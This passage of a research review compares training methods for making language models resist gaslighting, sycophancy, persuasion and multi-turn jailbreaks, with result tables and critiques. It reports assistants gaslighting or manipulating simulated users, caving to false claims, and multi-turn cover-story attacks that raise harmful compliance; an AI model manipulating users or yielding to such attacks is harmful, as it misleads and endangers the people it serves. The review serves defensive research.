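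S2 also had an advantage in the test. ChatGPT wrote the training and test histories by the same procedure, so S2 trained the models on conversations very like those in the test, while S1 never exposed them to a gaslighting assistant during training. Separating similar topics reduces the overlap in content, but not in style or tactics. Some of S2's lead may come from training on ChatGPT's way of gaslighting, and the lead could shrink on conversations produced differently. Testing the same models on histories from another source would show whether it does.

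### What the score rewards

The scores depend on GPT-4's ratings, so two people checked these by rating 248 replies from three versions of Vicuna: the original, the most harmful and the safest. Across the eight scales, the rank correlation between GPT-4 and each person ranged from 0.61 to 0.81, where 1 means that two raters put the replies in exactly the same order. The two people agreed with each other somewhat less, at 0.43 to 0.75.

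This is good support for large differences, such as Vicuna's rise from 3.78 to 4.60, but weaker support for small ones, such as the 0.02 that DPO added for Mistral. The team chose the 248 replies to spread GPT-4's ratings across the scale. Agreement is easier to achieve on such a set than on the replies of a well-trained model, most of which would have negative ratings close to zero.

A more basic problem is that the score cannot distinguish resistance to gaslighting from constant reassurance. Li and colleagues state that under S1 the assistant should always encourage and comfort the user. But if the knitter in debt really is spending too much, honest advice might cause some self-doubt and lower the score, while empty praise would raise it. This is a real risk, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that SFT on warm replies can make models more sycophantic. Li and colleagues did not test whether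 the trained models could still tell users something unwelcome but true.

### Newer models

All three models are old and have about 7 billion parameters, so current models may not show gains of the same size. The problem seems to persist, though in a subtler form. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a hidden objective in conversations with a simulated user. In 13,000 conversations, a judge model found no case of an assistant flatly denying facts. Assistants did obscure matters or try to shift how the user saw their own situation, and these two tactics each averaged between 2 and 3 out of 10 for intensity. Yue and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training penalises the blatant forms and leaves the subtle ones. The subtle forms are closer to what Li and colleagues trained against, but in *CogManip* the pressure came from the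 assistant's instructions instead of a bad conversation history.

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as counsellors for simulated clients designed to draw out harmful replies. On the first attempt, the judge model found gaslighting in 38% of cases for MiniMax M2.5, the lowest rate, 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 90% for Gemma 4, the highest. After up to five rounds of revisions to the client's approach, every model's rate was above 93%.

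These rates are less alarming than they look, because a severity score of 2 out of 5 was enough for a reply to count as a failure. In one published example at that level, a client says that colleagues are deliberately leaving them out of meetings, and the counsellor acknowledges that this hurts before gently asking whether there could be another explanation. Many people would consider that reasonable counselling, and human annotators agreed less about this type of gaslighting than about most other harms in the study. Lee and colleagues' rates are therefore not comparable with Li and colleagues' scores, and training a model to avoid every such reply might produce one that never questions what a user believes.

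## One training stage or two: other comparisons

In the gaslighting experiment, SFT brought most of the improvement and DPO added a little. Studies comparing the two stages on harmful requests have had mixed results. A full comparison needs four versions of the same model: untrained, SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. The two-stage version should also get no more training than the others. Few studies meet both conditions, and almost all of their tests use single requests instead of long conversations.

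### DPO without SFT first

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) used OPT-350M, a Meta model with only 350 million parameters, for all four versions. The data came from hh-rlhf, which has about 160,000 training examples. SFT ran for two epochs (passes through the data), while DPO ran for one and used LoRA. The two-stage version went through both, so it had more training than the SFT-only or DPO-only version.

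A reward model scored the replies to 50 prompts containing violent keywords and 50 ordinary ones. Pant chose the cut-off scores for "harmless" and "helpful" after inspecting samples. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Training | Harmless replies | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 22 |
| SFT | 48 | 56 |
| DPO | 36 | 46 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44 | 66 |

Pant states in the abstract that the two-stage model did best on every metric, but SFT alone produced harmless replies more often. The difference is two replies out of 50, too small to show which model was safer. SFT's effect on helpfulness is large enough to be convincing, but the further 10 points from DPO amount to only five replies.

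The data may explain why DPO alone made the model less harmless. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports that GPT-4o-mini judged 87.2% of the rejected replies in hh-rlhf's single-turn conversations to be safe. Raters had often rejected a reply for being unhelpful. In some pairs the rejected reply was a refusal, so DPO on those pairs trains the model to comply.

DPO can also fail when the pairs have the right labels. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to use it on two generations of a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model. The model could follow instructions but usually complied with harmful requests. In one attempt, each pair contained a preferred refusal and the model's own harmful reply. The margin was positive for nearly every pair and its average reached 1.03, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

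With β at 0.1, a margin of 1.03 means the refusal became about 30,000 times as likely relative to the harmful reply. If the harmful reply was a million times as likely to begin with, the model would still almost never refuse. Menezes and colleagues therefore advise developers to check what the model writes. DPO on about 28,000 pairs from other sources did not make the second-generation model safer. SFT on refusals and helpful replies later brought its refusal rate to 97.2% on 218 harmful requests.

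DPO alone sometimes works. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* started from three chat models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, modified to remove their refusals. Ordinary DPO on about 7,400 pairs cut the average share of harmful replies across three sets of requests from 85% to 23.5%. Training took over 1,100 updates, and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, was 5 × 10⁻⁵. The failed Portuguese run made 153 updates at a fiftieth of that rate, so it may have changed the model too little.

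### What a second stage adds

The best-matched comparison is in *Post-Training Alignment Against Prompt Injection*, a 2025 student project by Sawant, Bartakke and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego. They prepared 20,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half ordinary instructions with helpful replies. The SFT-only and DPO-only versions trained on all 20,000. The two-stage version used half for SFT and the other half for DPO, so it received no extra data. The table gives results in per cent on 620 harmful and 326 harmless requests.

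| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, ASR | Llama-3.2-3B, helpful | Qwen3-4B, ASR | Qwen3-4B, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 17.5 | 9.0 | 37.4 |
| SFT | 42.4 | 54.3 | 7.9 | 46.0 |
| DPO | 39.2 | 62.6 | 8.9 | 40.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 29.7 | 60.8 | 2.7 | 72.4 |

The two-stage version had the lowest ASR on both models. On Qwen, every version trained on each of its examples once. On Llama, SFT ran for two epochs and DPO for three, so the two-stage version got more training than SFT alone and less than DPO alone. DPO barely changed Qwen on its own but had a large effect after SFT, even with half as many pairs. Sawant and colleagues suggest that the SFT checkpoint makes a better reference model.

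The sample replies suggest that some of the improvement may come from the model learning to answer at all, rather than learning to resist manipulation. When asked to name three programming languages commonly used for a "mobile app", the untrained Qwen wrote only "development.", and the judge model counted this as an over-refusal. Both untrained models often continued the user's text as if completing a document. Qwen is normally a capable assistant, so the 37.4% helpfulness score probably reflects how the team presented the prompts.

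In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) also found a large benefit from the second stage. They first trained four base models with SFT on 16,000 general and 4,000 safety examples, then applied DPO using pairs from BeaverTails, a collection of replies to harmful requests. They tested the models on harmful requests stated plainly and rewritten in 20 ways, five of which used persuasion. The next table gives ASR in per cent.

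| Requests | Model | None | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All versions | Llama-2-7B | 41.3 | 26.0 | 9.1 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 40.7 | 11.3 | 1.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.0 | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| | Mistral-7B | 41.4 | 30.2 | 3.8 |
| Persuasive versions | Llama-2-7B | 18.7 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 13.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| | Mistral-7B | 16.2 | 10.3 | 0.5 |

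DPO removed between 65% and 91% of the successful attacks that remained after SFT. But the two-stage models had extra data and training, and the team did not test whether more SFT would have done as well. The persuasive requests were also weak attacks. The untrained models complied with 70–78% of the plain requests but far fewer of the persuasive ones, so low compliance with the persuasive requests is only modest evidence of resistance to manipulation.

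According to the published results, DPO also lowered Mistral's MMLU score from 48.3% to 41.5%. The same table gives Llama-2 the same score and spread as Mistral after DPO, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. The other two models lost 1 to 3 points.

### When the second stage undoes the first

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, found much less benefit from DPO. In their method, a model reads a few harmful and harmless requests and writes its own guideline for telling them apart. It revises the guideline four times after seeing its mistakes, then picks the version that scores best on its own tests. It uses this guideline to write replies, and SFT then trains it to give the same replies without the guideline.

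SFT used 200 harmful and 200 harmless examples. The team then sampled several replies per prompt from the SFT model and paired its correct replies with its mistakes. Starting from the SFT checkpoint, they ran DPO on 240 of these pairs, half of them for harmless requests. The two-stage model therefore received more training than the SFT model, and no version received DPO alone. The last two rows of the table show attacks that a search program adapted to each model, with about 12 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

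| Test | Qwen3-8B, none | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Qwen3-14B, none | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, WildJailbreak | 51.4 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 47.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Over-refusal, WildJailbreak | 3.3 | 16.7 | 15.7 | 3.8 | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| ASR, adapted wording | 76.0 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 54.0 | 28.0 | 51.0 |
| ASR, adapted suffixes | 84.0 | 58.0 | 65.0 | 82.0 | 57.6 | 64.0 |

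SFT produced nearly all of the gain in safety on WildJailbreak. DPO made both models refuse slightly fewer harmless requests, but it also made the 8B model slightly less safe. With more SFT examples, the models became steadily safer, but over-refusal rose sharply beyond 150 to 200 examples of each kind.

The result for adapted wording on the 14B model is more worrying. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that SFT lowered ASR to 26 points below the untrained model's level. After DPO, which started from the SFT checkpoint, ASR was only three points below that level, so DPO undid 23 of the 26 points. The differences of 5 to 7 points between the two stages in the other adapted tests could be due to chance, but this one is probably too large for that.

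Leaving the guideline in the prompt worked better than either training stage. With the guideline, the untrained 8B model gave unsafe replies to only 4.3% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests and refused 3.8% of the harmless ones. The team did not test this version against the adapted attacks.

### Weighting the reasoning and the answer

Researchers have also tried to make the second stage work better. One attempt concerns models that write out their reasoning before answering. Hu and colleagues found that in about 15% of failures, the two parts disagreed: either sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer, or faulty reasoning led to a safe one. Ordinary DPO treats the whole reply as a unit, so it may miss the part that went wrong. Alignment-Weighted DPO calculates a separate loss for each part:

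L = w_r L_r + w_a L_a

w_r = d_r / (d_r + d_a)

w_a = d_a / (d_r + d_a)

L_r and L_a are the DPO losses for the reasoning and the answer. A judge model scores how harmful each part is, and d_r and d_a are the rejected reply's scores for the two parts minus the chosen reply's. If d_r is 0.1 and d_a is 0.4, L_r gets a weight of 0.2 and L_a gets 0.8, so training focuses on the answer.

Before applying Alignment-Weighted DPO, the team added written reasoning to its SFT examples, which alone brought the average attack success rate (ASR) down to 5.4–7.6% across the four models. Alignment-Weighted DPO reduced it further, to 0.6–3.4%. To isolate the effect of the weights, the team also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same pairs with ordinary DPO. The ASR was 1.8% with ordinary DPO and 0.8% with the weighted version. About four-fifths of that difference came from encoded or encrypted requests. On persuasive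 requests, the rates were 0.7% and 0.6% respectively, so the weights probably make little difference to how well a model resists manipulative users.

The weights also depend on unreliable scores. When the team reworded the judge's instructions, the judge's new scores correlated with its old ones at 0.91 for answers but only 0.58 for reasoning.

### Ordering the pairs by difficulty

Staged-Competence, the method that *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* proposes, keeps the ordinary DPO loss and changes the order of the pairs. The model first answers every training prompt, and a separate program turns the answer and the two replies in the pair into vectors. The score for each pair is

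score = cos(own answer, safe reply) − cos(own answer, unsafe reply)

where cos measures how similar two vectors are. A high score means that the model already answers much like the safe reply, so the pair is easy.

The developer sorts the pairs from easy to hard and divides them into three equal groups, one for each stage of training. Within a stage, the share of the group available for training grows roughly as √(t/T), where t is the current step and T is the number of steps in the stage, so about half of the group is available after a quarter of the stage. At the end of each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference model. This resets every margin to zero, which makes the updates large again.

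Compared with ordinary DPO, this method reduced harmful replies from 23.5% to 9.9% and the attack success rate across five attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%, averaged over three models with three training runs each. It used the same number of updates for two of the models and fewer for the third, so extra training can't explain the gain. MMLU scores fell by 1 to 3 points, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed close to zero. The gain was smallest for Llama under PAIR, the attack most similar to a persistent user, where the two methods' results were too close to tell apart.

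The order of the pairs seems to matter more than updating the reference model. Gradually introducing harder pairs with a fixed reference model reduced harmful replies by 9.7 points. Updating the reference model between stages but shuffling the pairs within each stage reduced them by about 4.5 points. The study has no SFT version, so it can't show whether a developer who starts with SFT would still benefit. The original chat models, with their refusals intact, already gave few harmful replies, which left little room for improvement.

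### Why the results disagree

The starting model explains part of the disagreement. In Hu and colleagues' results, DPO lowered ASR by 26 points on Mistral, where SFT had left many failures, but by only 8 on Llama-3.1-8B. DPO also helped the weakest model most in the gaslighting experiment. A model can also start too far from the desired behaviour, as the Portuguese model may have.

A model's refusal rate after SFT is a poor predictor of how DPO will change it. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) applied SFT and then DPO with 20,000 pairs to several models. After SFT, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B each refused 92.8% of harmful Arabic prompts and about 22% of harmless ones. DPO raised these rates to 96.2% and 31.3% for Llama, and lowered them to 86.1% and 17.9% for Qwen. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports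 that DPO's main effect in Hausa was to reduce refusals of harmless requests, which SFT had increased.

It also matters how clearly the two replies in a pair differ in safety. In PKU-SafeRLHF, another common safety dataset, GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the preferred replies to be unsafe, because raters had only marked which of two replies was safer. The Staged-Competence team kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, which left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and hh-rlhf combined. Pant used hh-rlhf without such a filter. Wang, Zhu and colleagues had clearer pairs, but half of them taught the model to answer instead of refuse, which could have weakened its resistance to adapted attacks.

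The third likely cause is how much the test differs from the training examples. Li and colleagues' training and test conversations were very similar, which may have favoured SFT. In the Staged-Competence study, a simple classifier could distinguish training prompts from test prompts almost perfectly. After ordinary DPO, the models gave harmful replies to 29.7% of requests on topics that were rare in training, compared with 16.5% on common ones. The adapted attacks on Qwen3-14B differed even more from its training data, and the second stage made the model perform worse against them.

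No study varied these three factors separately, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the explanation is tentative. A developer can still guard against a harmful second stage by keeping the SFT checkpoint and testing both versions with new attacks. Reusing prompts that failed against the SFT model could miss weaknesses introduced by the second stage, since the attacks that exposed the problem in Qwen3-14B were adapted to each version.

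## Resisting false claims while accepting corrections

Training a model to resist manipulation can make it stubborn, meaning it rejects valid corrections along with false claims. A receptive model, by contrast, changes a wrong answer when the user offers a valid correction. A model tends to become stubborn when the user is wrong in every training conversation, because it can then get every example right by never changing its answer.

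SFT can teach this habit as well as DPO can. In *Resist and Update* (2026), SFT on examples of resistance alone produced a model that held firm every time, even against three styles of pressure absent from training. But it changed its answer only 1% of the time when it had evidence for a different one. SFT on examples of both behaviours worked well only on conversations similar to the training data.

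### Persuasion-Balanced Training

Persuasion-Balanced Training uses simulated debates to make preference pairs for both resisting false claims and accepting corrections. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B discuss trivia questions with known answers. Both models first answer independently, because otherwise the second usually adopts the first one's answer. At each later turn, the speaker writes several replies under different instructions, such as to argue from logic, to appeal to emotion, or to accept whatever the other model says. Each reply starts a new branch, so one question produces a tree of conversations. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

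Every reply y in the tree gets a score:

s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of s over the replies that directly follow y

Here correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the right answer is "Ana", a model has given it, and the other model argues for "Ben". A reply that defends "Ana" and leads to two correct final replies scores 3. A reply that accepts "Ben" and leads to one correct final reply out of two scores 1. Both replies follow the same conversation history, so they form a preference pair with the first as the chosen reply. If the model had started with "Ben" and the other had argued for "Ana", the same scoring would usually favour a reply that accepts the correction.

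The team kept only pairs whose replies gave different answers, and balanced the examples of resisting and accepting. It ran 240 steps of SFT on the chosen replies, followed by DPO. The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over three training runs, on a test where half the examples call for resisting and half for accepting.

| Model | Training | Resisting a wrong answer | Accepting a right answer | Overall |
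|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| | Resist-only | 64.7 | 22.4 | 43.6 |
| | Balanced | 53.0 | 59.2 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 43.2 |
| | Resist-only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 37.1 |
| | Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| | Resist-only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| | Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Resist-only training made all three models worse overall than no training. Balanced training improved resistance to false claims by 26 to 35 points and changed acceptance of corrections by between −6 and +7 points. Both Llama models resisted more after balanced training than after resist-only training, so resisting false claims and accepting corrections don't always conflict.

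Testing only resistance can hide a loss of accuracy. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the accuracy of the untrained 70B model fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. After resist-only training, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but it started at 43.9% because the model had stopped answering questions in some runs. After balanced training, accuracy was 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it. Balanced training worked less well on the smaller models. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy before any challenge from 61.6% to 54.7%. On a separate test with misleading arguments, it cut the share of false claims that the 70B model adopted from 60.8% to 22.7%, but barely helped Mistral (44.0% to 41.8%).

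Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fitted a regression to the decisions of a trained Llama-3.1-8B model to find out what determines when it changes its answer. The model's own probabilities for the two competing answers alone predicted about 96% of the decisions, and how confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Balanced training therefore seems to teach a model to choose whichever answer it rates as more probable. This works when the model has learned the relevant facts, but offers little protection when it rates a falsehood as more probable than the truth.

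The published results don't include the SFT checkpoint, so they can't show how much DPO added.

### Three turns of persuasion in DuET-PD

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, built a test called DuET-PD from 2,246 multiple-choice questions. 1,300 cover knowledge in 13 subjects, and 946 concern safety and have one safe option. The model first answers without pressure. If it is right, a simulated user argues for a plausible wrong option, and if it is wrong, the user argues for the right one. The user makes three appeals of the same kind, which can be plain repetition, logic, evidence, expert opinion, institutional authority, positive emotion or negative emotion. After each appeal, the team asks the original question again, but leaves this check out of the conversation history.

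The test counts a change to the right answer as an accepted correction even if the user merely repeated that answer, so acceptance may just be deference. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted 98.74% of corrections on knowledge questions, but it also dropped 96.65% of its right answers. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) similarly reports that casual, assertive rebuttals persuaded models 84.5% of the time and changed right and wrong answers alike. A high acceptance rate is good evidence of receptiveness only if the model also rejects most false claims.

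Models that respond to arguments can also be misled by bad ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped 40.9% of their right answers when the user cited supposed evidence, compared with 32.2% when the user simply repeated the claim. For seven smaller open models, repetition was slightly more effective (76.0%) than supposed evidence (74.0%). The GPT models also accepted more corrections when these came with evidence, so they seem to have responded to the content of an appeal but couldn't reliably tell good evidence from bad.

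The paper's best-known figure is GPT-4o's accuracy of 27.32% on knowledge questions after three misleading appeals. Tan and colleagues describe this as how often the model kept its correct answer, but it is a share of all questions, including those it got wrong at the start. GPT-4o initially answered 55.85% correctly and then dropped 51.08% of those answers:

55.85% × (1 − 0.5108) = 27.32%

It therefore kept about 49% of its correct answers. That is still a poor result, but much better than 27%.

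### Balanced DPO on Llama

Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Meta had already fine-tuned this model, so they added no SFT stage. For each misleading appeal, they made one preference pair that favoured a refutation by GPT-4o mini over Llama's own reply, and another that favoured the right answer when the question was asked again. The balanced version, which they call Holistic DPO, added similar pairs for accepting corrections, nearly doubling the data from 25,610 to 48,332 pairs. The table also includes a model without this training that was instructed to weigh evidence carefully. All figures are percentages.

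| Questions | Measure | Before | Instruction | Resist-only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Initially correct | 37.38 | 37.38 | 36.46 | 37.54 |
| | Wrongful flips | 96.65 | 94.77 | 6.57 | 73.54 |
| | Corrections accepted | 98.74 | 98.60 | 14.35 | 89.44 |
| Safety | Initially correct | 72.03 | 72.03 | 90.04 | 88.98 |
| | Wrongful flips | 94.16 | 81.05 | 0.67 | 13.98 |
| | Corrections accepted | 71.65 | 87.34 | 1.22 | 70.33 |

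On safety questions, resist-only training almost eliminated wrongful flips, but the model also stopped accepting corrections. This barely affected its overall accuracy because it had been right about most of the questions from the start. After three rounds of corrections, it answered 90.16% of all safety questions correctly, close to the untrained model's 92.07%.

Balanced training cut the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers under misleading persuasion by 80 percentage points, while keeping its acceptance of safety corrections near the original level. The paper's abstract reports this as a rise in accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54%, but part of that rise comes from better initial answers. If the share of initially correct answers had stayed at 72.03%, accuracy would have reached about 62%.

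After balanced training, 73.54% of right answers on knowledge questions were still vulnerable. One likely reason is that the model lacked the knowledge to distinguish a false claim from a correction. The mix of training data may also have contributed. Llama was initially wrong on about 63% of knowledge questions, so the user was usually right, and a model that couldn't judge the claim would do best by agreeing. On safety questions the user was usually wrong, so the same model would do best by holding firm.

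The amount of training mattered almost as much as the balance. With a fifth of the resist-only data, or 5,404 pairs, Llama abandoned 72.14% of its correct answers to knowledge questions and accepted 92.25% of corrections, both slightly better than with full balanced training. On safety questions, the same run produced 13.64% wrongful flips and accepted 64.76% of corrections, but doubling the resist-only data reduced acceptance of safety corrections to 10.39%. With balanced pairs, the results depended much less on when training stopped.

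The acceptance figures for safety are also based on few questions. After training, the model was initially wrong on only about 50 of the 472 safety questions in the test half, although the team tried each with all seven kinds of appeal.

*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) compared both training methods with its own, R-FT, on 800 clinical questions. The method from DuET-PD accepted 98.0% of valid corrections but scored 35.7% on a combined measure that also counts resistance to pressure. Persuasion-Balanced Training accepted 78.4% and scored 68.4%, while R-FT accepted 59.7% and scored 90.0%. R-FT had the best combined score but rejected about two in five valid corrections, which could be a serious fault in a clinical setting.

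### Reward decomposition

Balanced pairs show a model when to change its answer, but they don't necessarily separate evidence from pressure. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to separate the two using a reward with several parts. They generated 800 topics, each with a question and two short passages of evidence supporting opposite answers. A simulated user always argues for the same answer, speaking as a student, a professional or a Nobel laureate. In half the prompts, the evidence contradicts the user.

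The model first answers with each passage and no pressure. A separate language model then checks whether its reply under pressure agrees with the unpressured answer to the same passage. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Not contradicting the unpressured answer |
| Context fidelity | Making claims that follow from the unpressured answer |
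| Position consistency | Taking the side of the evidence when it contradicts the user |
| Agreement penalty (subtracted) | Hedging, or agreeing with the user's opinion |
| Factual correctness | The same as context fidelity, but only for maths and physics |

Since the standard changes with the passage, a model can't get a high reward by repeating one answer regardless of the evidence. The factual term measures agreement with the model's own unpressured reply, so it doesn't need an answer key. As defined, the agreement penalty also reduces the model's reward when it agrees with a user whose claim the evidence supports.

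Training begins with SFT on the unpressured answers and continues with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After training, the rate at which five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters accepted a wrong answer suggested by the user fell by 16 to 17 percentage points, although training had not included this form of pressure. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, so it still gave in more than half the time. The gains against a follow-up "Are you sure?" were at most 4 points, but before training, the models hardly ever gave in on this version of the test. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was already zero, although Stengel-Eskin and colleagues saw its accuracy fall by 27 points after a similar challenge. The test may have been too mild to show an effect.

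Mohsin and colleagues measured how much Llama-3.1-8B's replies contradicted each other as pressure increased, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.030 before training, 0.143 after SFT and 0.031 after SFT and then GRPO. They write that SFT helped modestly, but by this measure it made the model less consistent, perhaps because none of the SFT examples contained pressure. GRPO without SFT resulted in a score of 0.118, so SFT was useful preparation for GRPO even though it did harm by itself.

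These scores call for some caution. On factual questions, the full procedure did not make Llama-3.1-8B more consistent. The paper also lists identical results for factual and opinion questions after training, which may be a copying error. The main text and an appendix give opposite interpretations of the measure of faithfulness to evidence. Training did not improve results on opinion questions where the user appealed to their own emotional investment.

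### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use the Bayesian Truth Serum instead of answer keys or preference pairs. This scoring rule, devised for surveys, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

During training, the model writes 64 replies to a true-or-false question that includes the user's opinion. Each reply gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". The reward for a reply with answer k is

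log (actual share of k / predicted share of k) + prediction score

The actual share comes from the 64 replies, and the predicted share is the geometric mean of their predictions. A reply's prediction score is zero if its predictions match the actual shares exactly, and negative otherwise.

Suppose the user says "true", and every reply predicts that 75% will answer "true", but only 60% do. The first term is log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, for "true" and log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, for "false". The prediction score is −0.05 for every reply, so the total is −0.28 for "true" and 0.42 for "false". GRPO then makes "false" more likely. The method relies on honest answers tending to be more common than predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the model and with a large enough group, an honest answer gets a higher average score than one that copies the user.

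On SmolLM3-3B, adding the user's opinion changed 23% of answers before training and 4% after. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. These results come from 100 test questions and a single training run. On three of four other models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, training reduced the share of changed answers only slightly or not at all, and none of the three differences was significant.

Where correct answers are available, ordinary SFT seems a better choice. Training on the same questions, paired with varied user opinions and the correct answers, reduced SmolLM3's rate of changed answers to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation. The theory also doesn't fully explain the result, since rewarding only accurate predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward did.

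This method does little to teach the model to accept corrections. The user gives an opinion without evidence, and the measure counts any change of answer as sycophancy, even a change from wrong to right. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so if the model firmly believes something false, training could preserve the error.

### Steering attention without training

A developer can also separate pressure from evidence while the model is answering, without changing its parameters. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, tested this on CoPE-Bench, which presents each question in six ways. One version is neutral. Two add a user's claim, one right and one wrong, and two add a passage, one supporting the model's answer and one contradicting it. The sixth combines a wrong claim with a contradicting passage. In that version, if the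 model originally says Ana, the user says Ben and the passage supports Cara, the model's reply shows whether it kept its answer, followed the user or followed the passage.

In their method, called SPAE, the model first quotes the parts of the prompt that contain pressure and those that contain evidence. While it writes the answer, the software changes how much attention it pays to each part, meaning how strongly it draws on those tokens. If tokens with pressure originally receive a share s of the attention, their new share is

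αs / (1 − s + αs)

With α at 0.3, a share of 40% falls to about 17%. The software then increases the share for evidence.

On Qwen3.5-9B, SPAE reduced how often the model followed a wrong claim from 24.5% to 6.0%, and raised how often it followed a contradicting passage from 50.5% to 60.2%. It achieved the best balance of the two on all five models tested (4 to 27 billion parameters). None of the competing methods used SFT or DPO, so the study can't show whether steering works better than balanced training.

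In a two-turn version, the model received the claim and the passage after it had answered. Qwen3.5-9B followed the passage 30.1% of the time without help, 52.6% with an instruction to distinguish claims from evidence, and 75.1% with SPAE. The instruction helped far more here than a similar one Tan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B on knowledge questions, possibly because the models and tasks differed.

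Steering requires access to the model's internal calculations and an extra call to the model for each answer. Removing all attention to the user's claim also reduced accuracy when the claim was right, from 97.3% to 92.9% on Qwen3.5-9B. A more basic limitation is that the contradicting passages were false by design. Because He and colleagues used only questions the model had first answered correctly, "updating" meant replacing a true answer with whatever the passage supported. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model uses supplied information without testing whether it accepts genuine corrections.

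### Judging the source

If a model trusts every passage it is given, a manipulative user could mislead it by pasting in an invented one. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) argues that training a model only to resist bare claims and accept reasoned ones can't prevent this. If the labels depend only on whether a message contains reasons, the training loss is the same whether or not the message's source is reliable. Preference optimisation on examples labelled by source reliability taught a model to accept testimony from reliable sources and reject it from unreliable ones. SFT on the same target answers did not, which suggests that preference optimisation can teach a distinction that imitation doesn't. But users can also attribute an invented claim to a reliable source, and the model often can't check the attribution from the conversation alone.

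## Conversations that lead step by step to a harmful request

A user can hide a harmful request by spreading it over several turns that each look harmless, instead of arguing for it.

### Why a spread-out request succeeds

*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well spreading a harmful request over several turns works on five models, all now old. It used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. When asked outright, Llama-3-70B complied with 0.5% of the requests and GPT-4o with 7.0%. When an automated attacker led up to the same requests over several turns, the rates rose to 44.5% and 24.0%. Claude 3.5, the most resistant of the five, went from 0.5% to 6.0%.

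A model can usually tell what a user wants from a single request, but in a longer conversation it has to work this out from several messages. In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) tested whether hiding the purpose of a harmful request or adding turns does more to raise the attack success rate (ASR). GPT-4o almost always refused plain harmful requests (0.6% ASR), and repeating them over three turns made little difference (0.9%). With a cover story that made the request seem well-meant, ASR was 64.7% in a single message and 87.6% over three turns. However, the extra turns lowered Llama-3-8B's ASR from 36.8% to 13.4%, perhaps because the smaller model had trouble following the longer story.

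The helpful replies already in the conversation history also make another one more likely, like the earlier concessions in the PNAS study.

### Why training on single prompts transfers poorly

Preference training often uses single prompts. The loss depends only on those prompts, so a low loss does not limit what the model does after a conversation history that was not in its training data. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can have the same loss even if one is safe at every turn of a conversation and the other is unsafe at every turn.

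Small risks also add up. If the chance of a harmful reply is at least p at each turn, given that none has occurred yet, the chance of at least one in T turns is at least

1 − (1 − p)^T

With p at 5%, this comes to 40% after ten turns.

The same team trained Llama-3.1-8B with seven existing methods, including SFT, DPO and DOOR, on 400 harmful requests that each had a preferred and a rejected reply. Averaged over seven multi-turn attacks, the attack success rate was 59.9% before training and between 58.9% and 61.7% after it, depending on the method. Five of the seven methods raised it slightly.

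### Training on whole conversations

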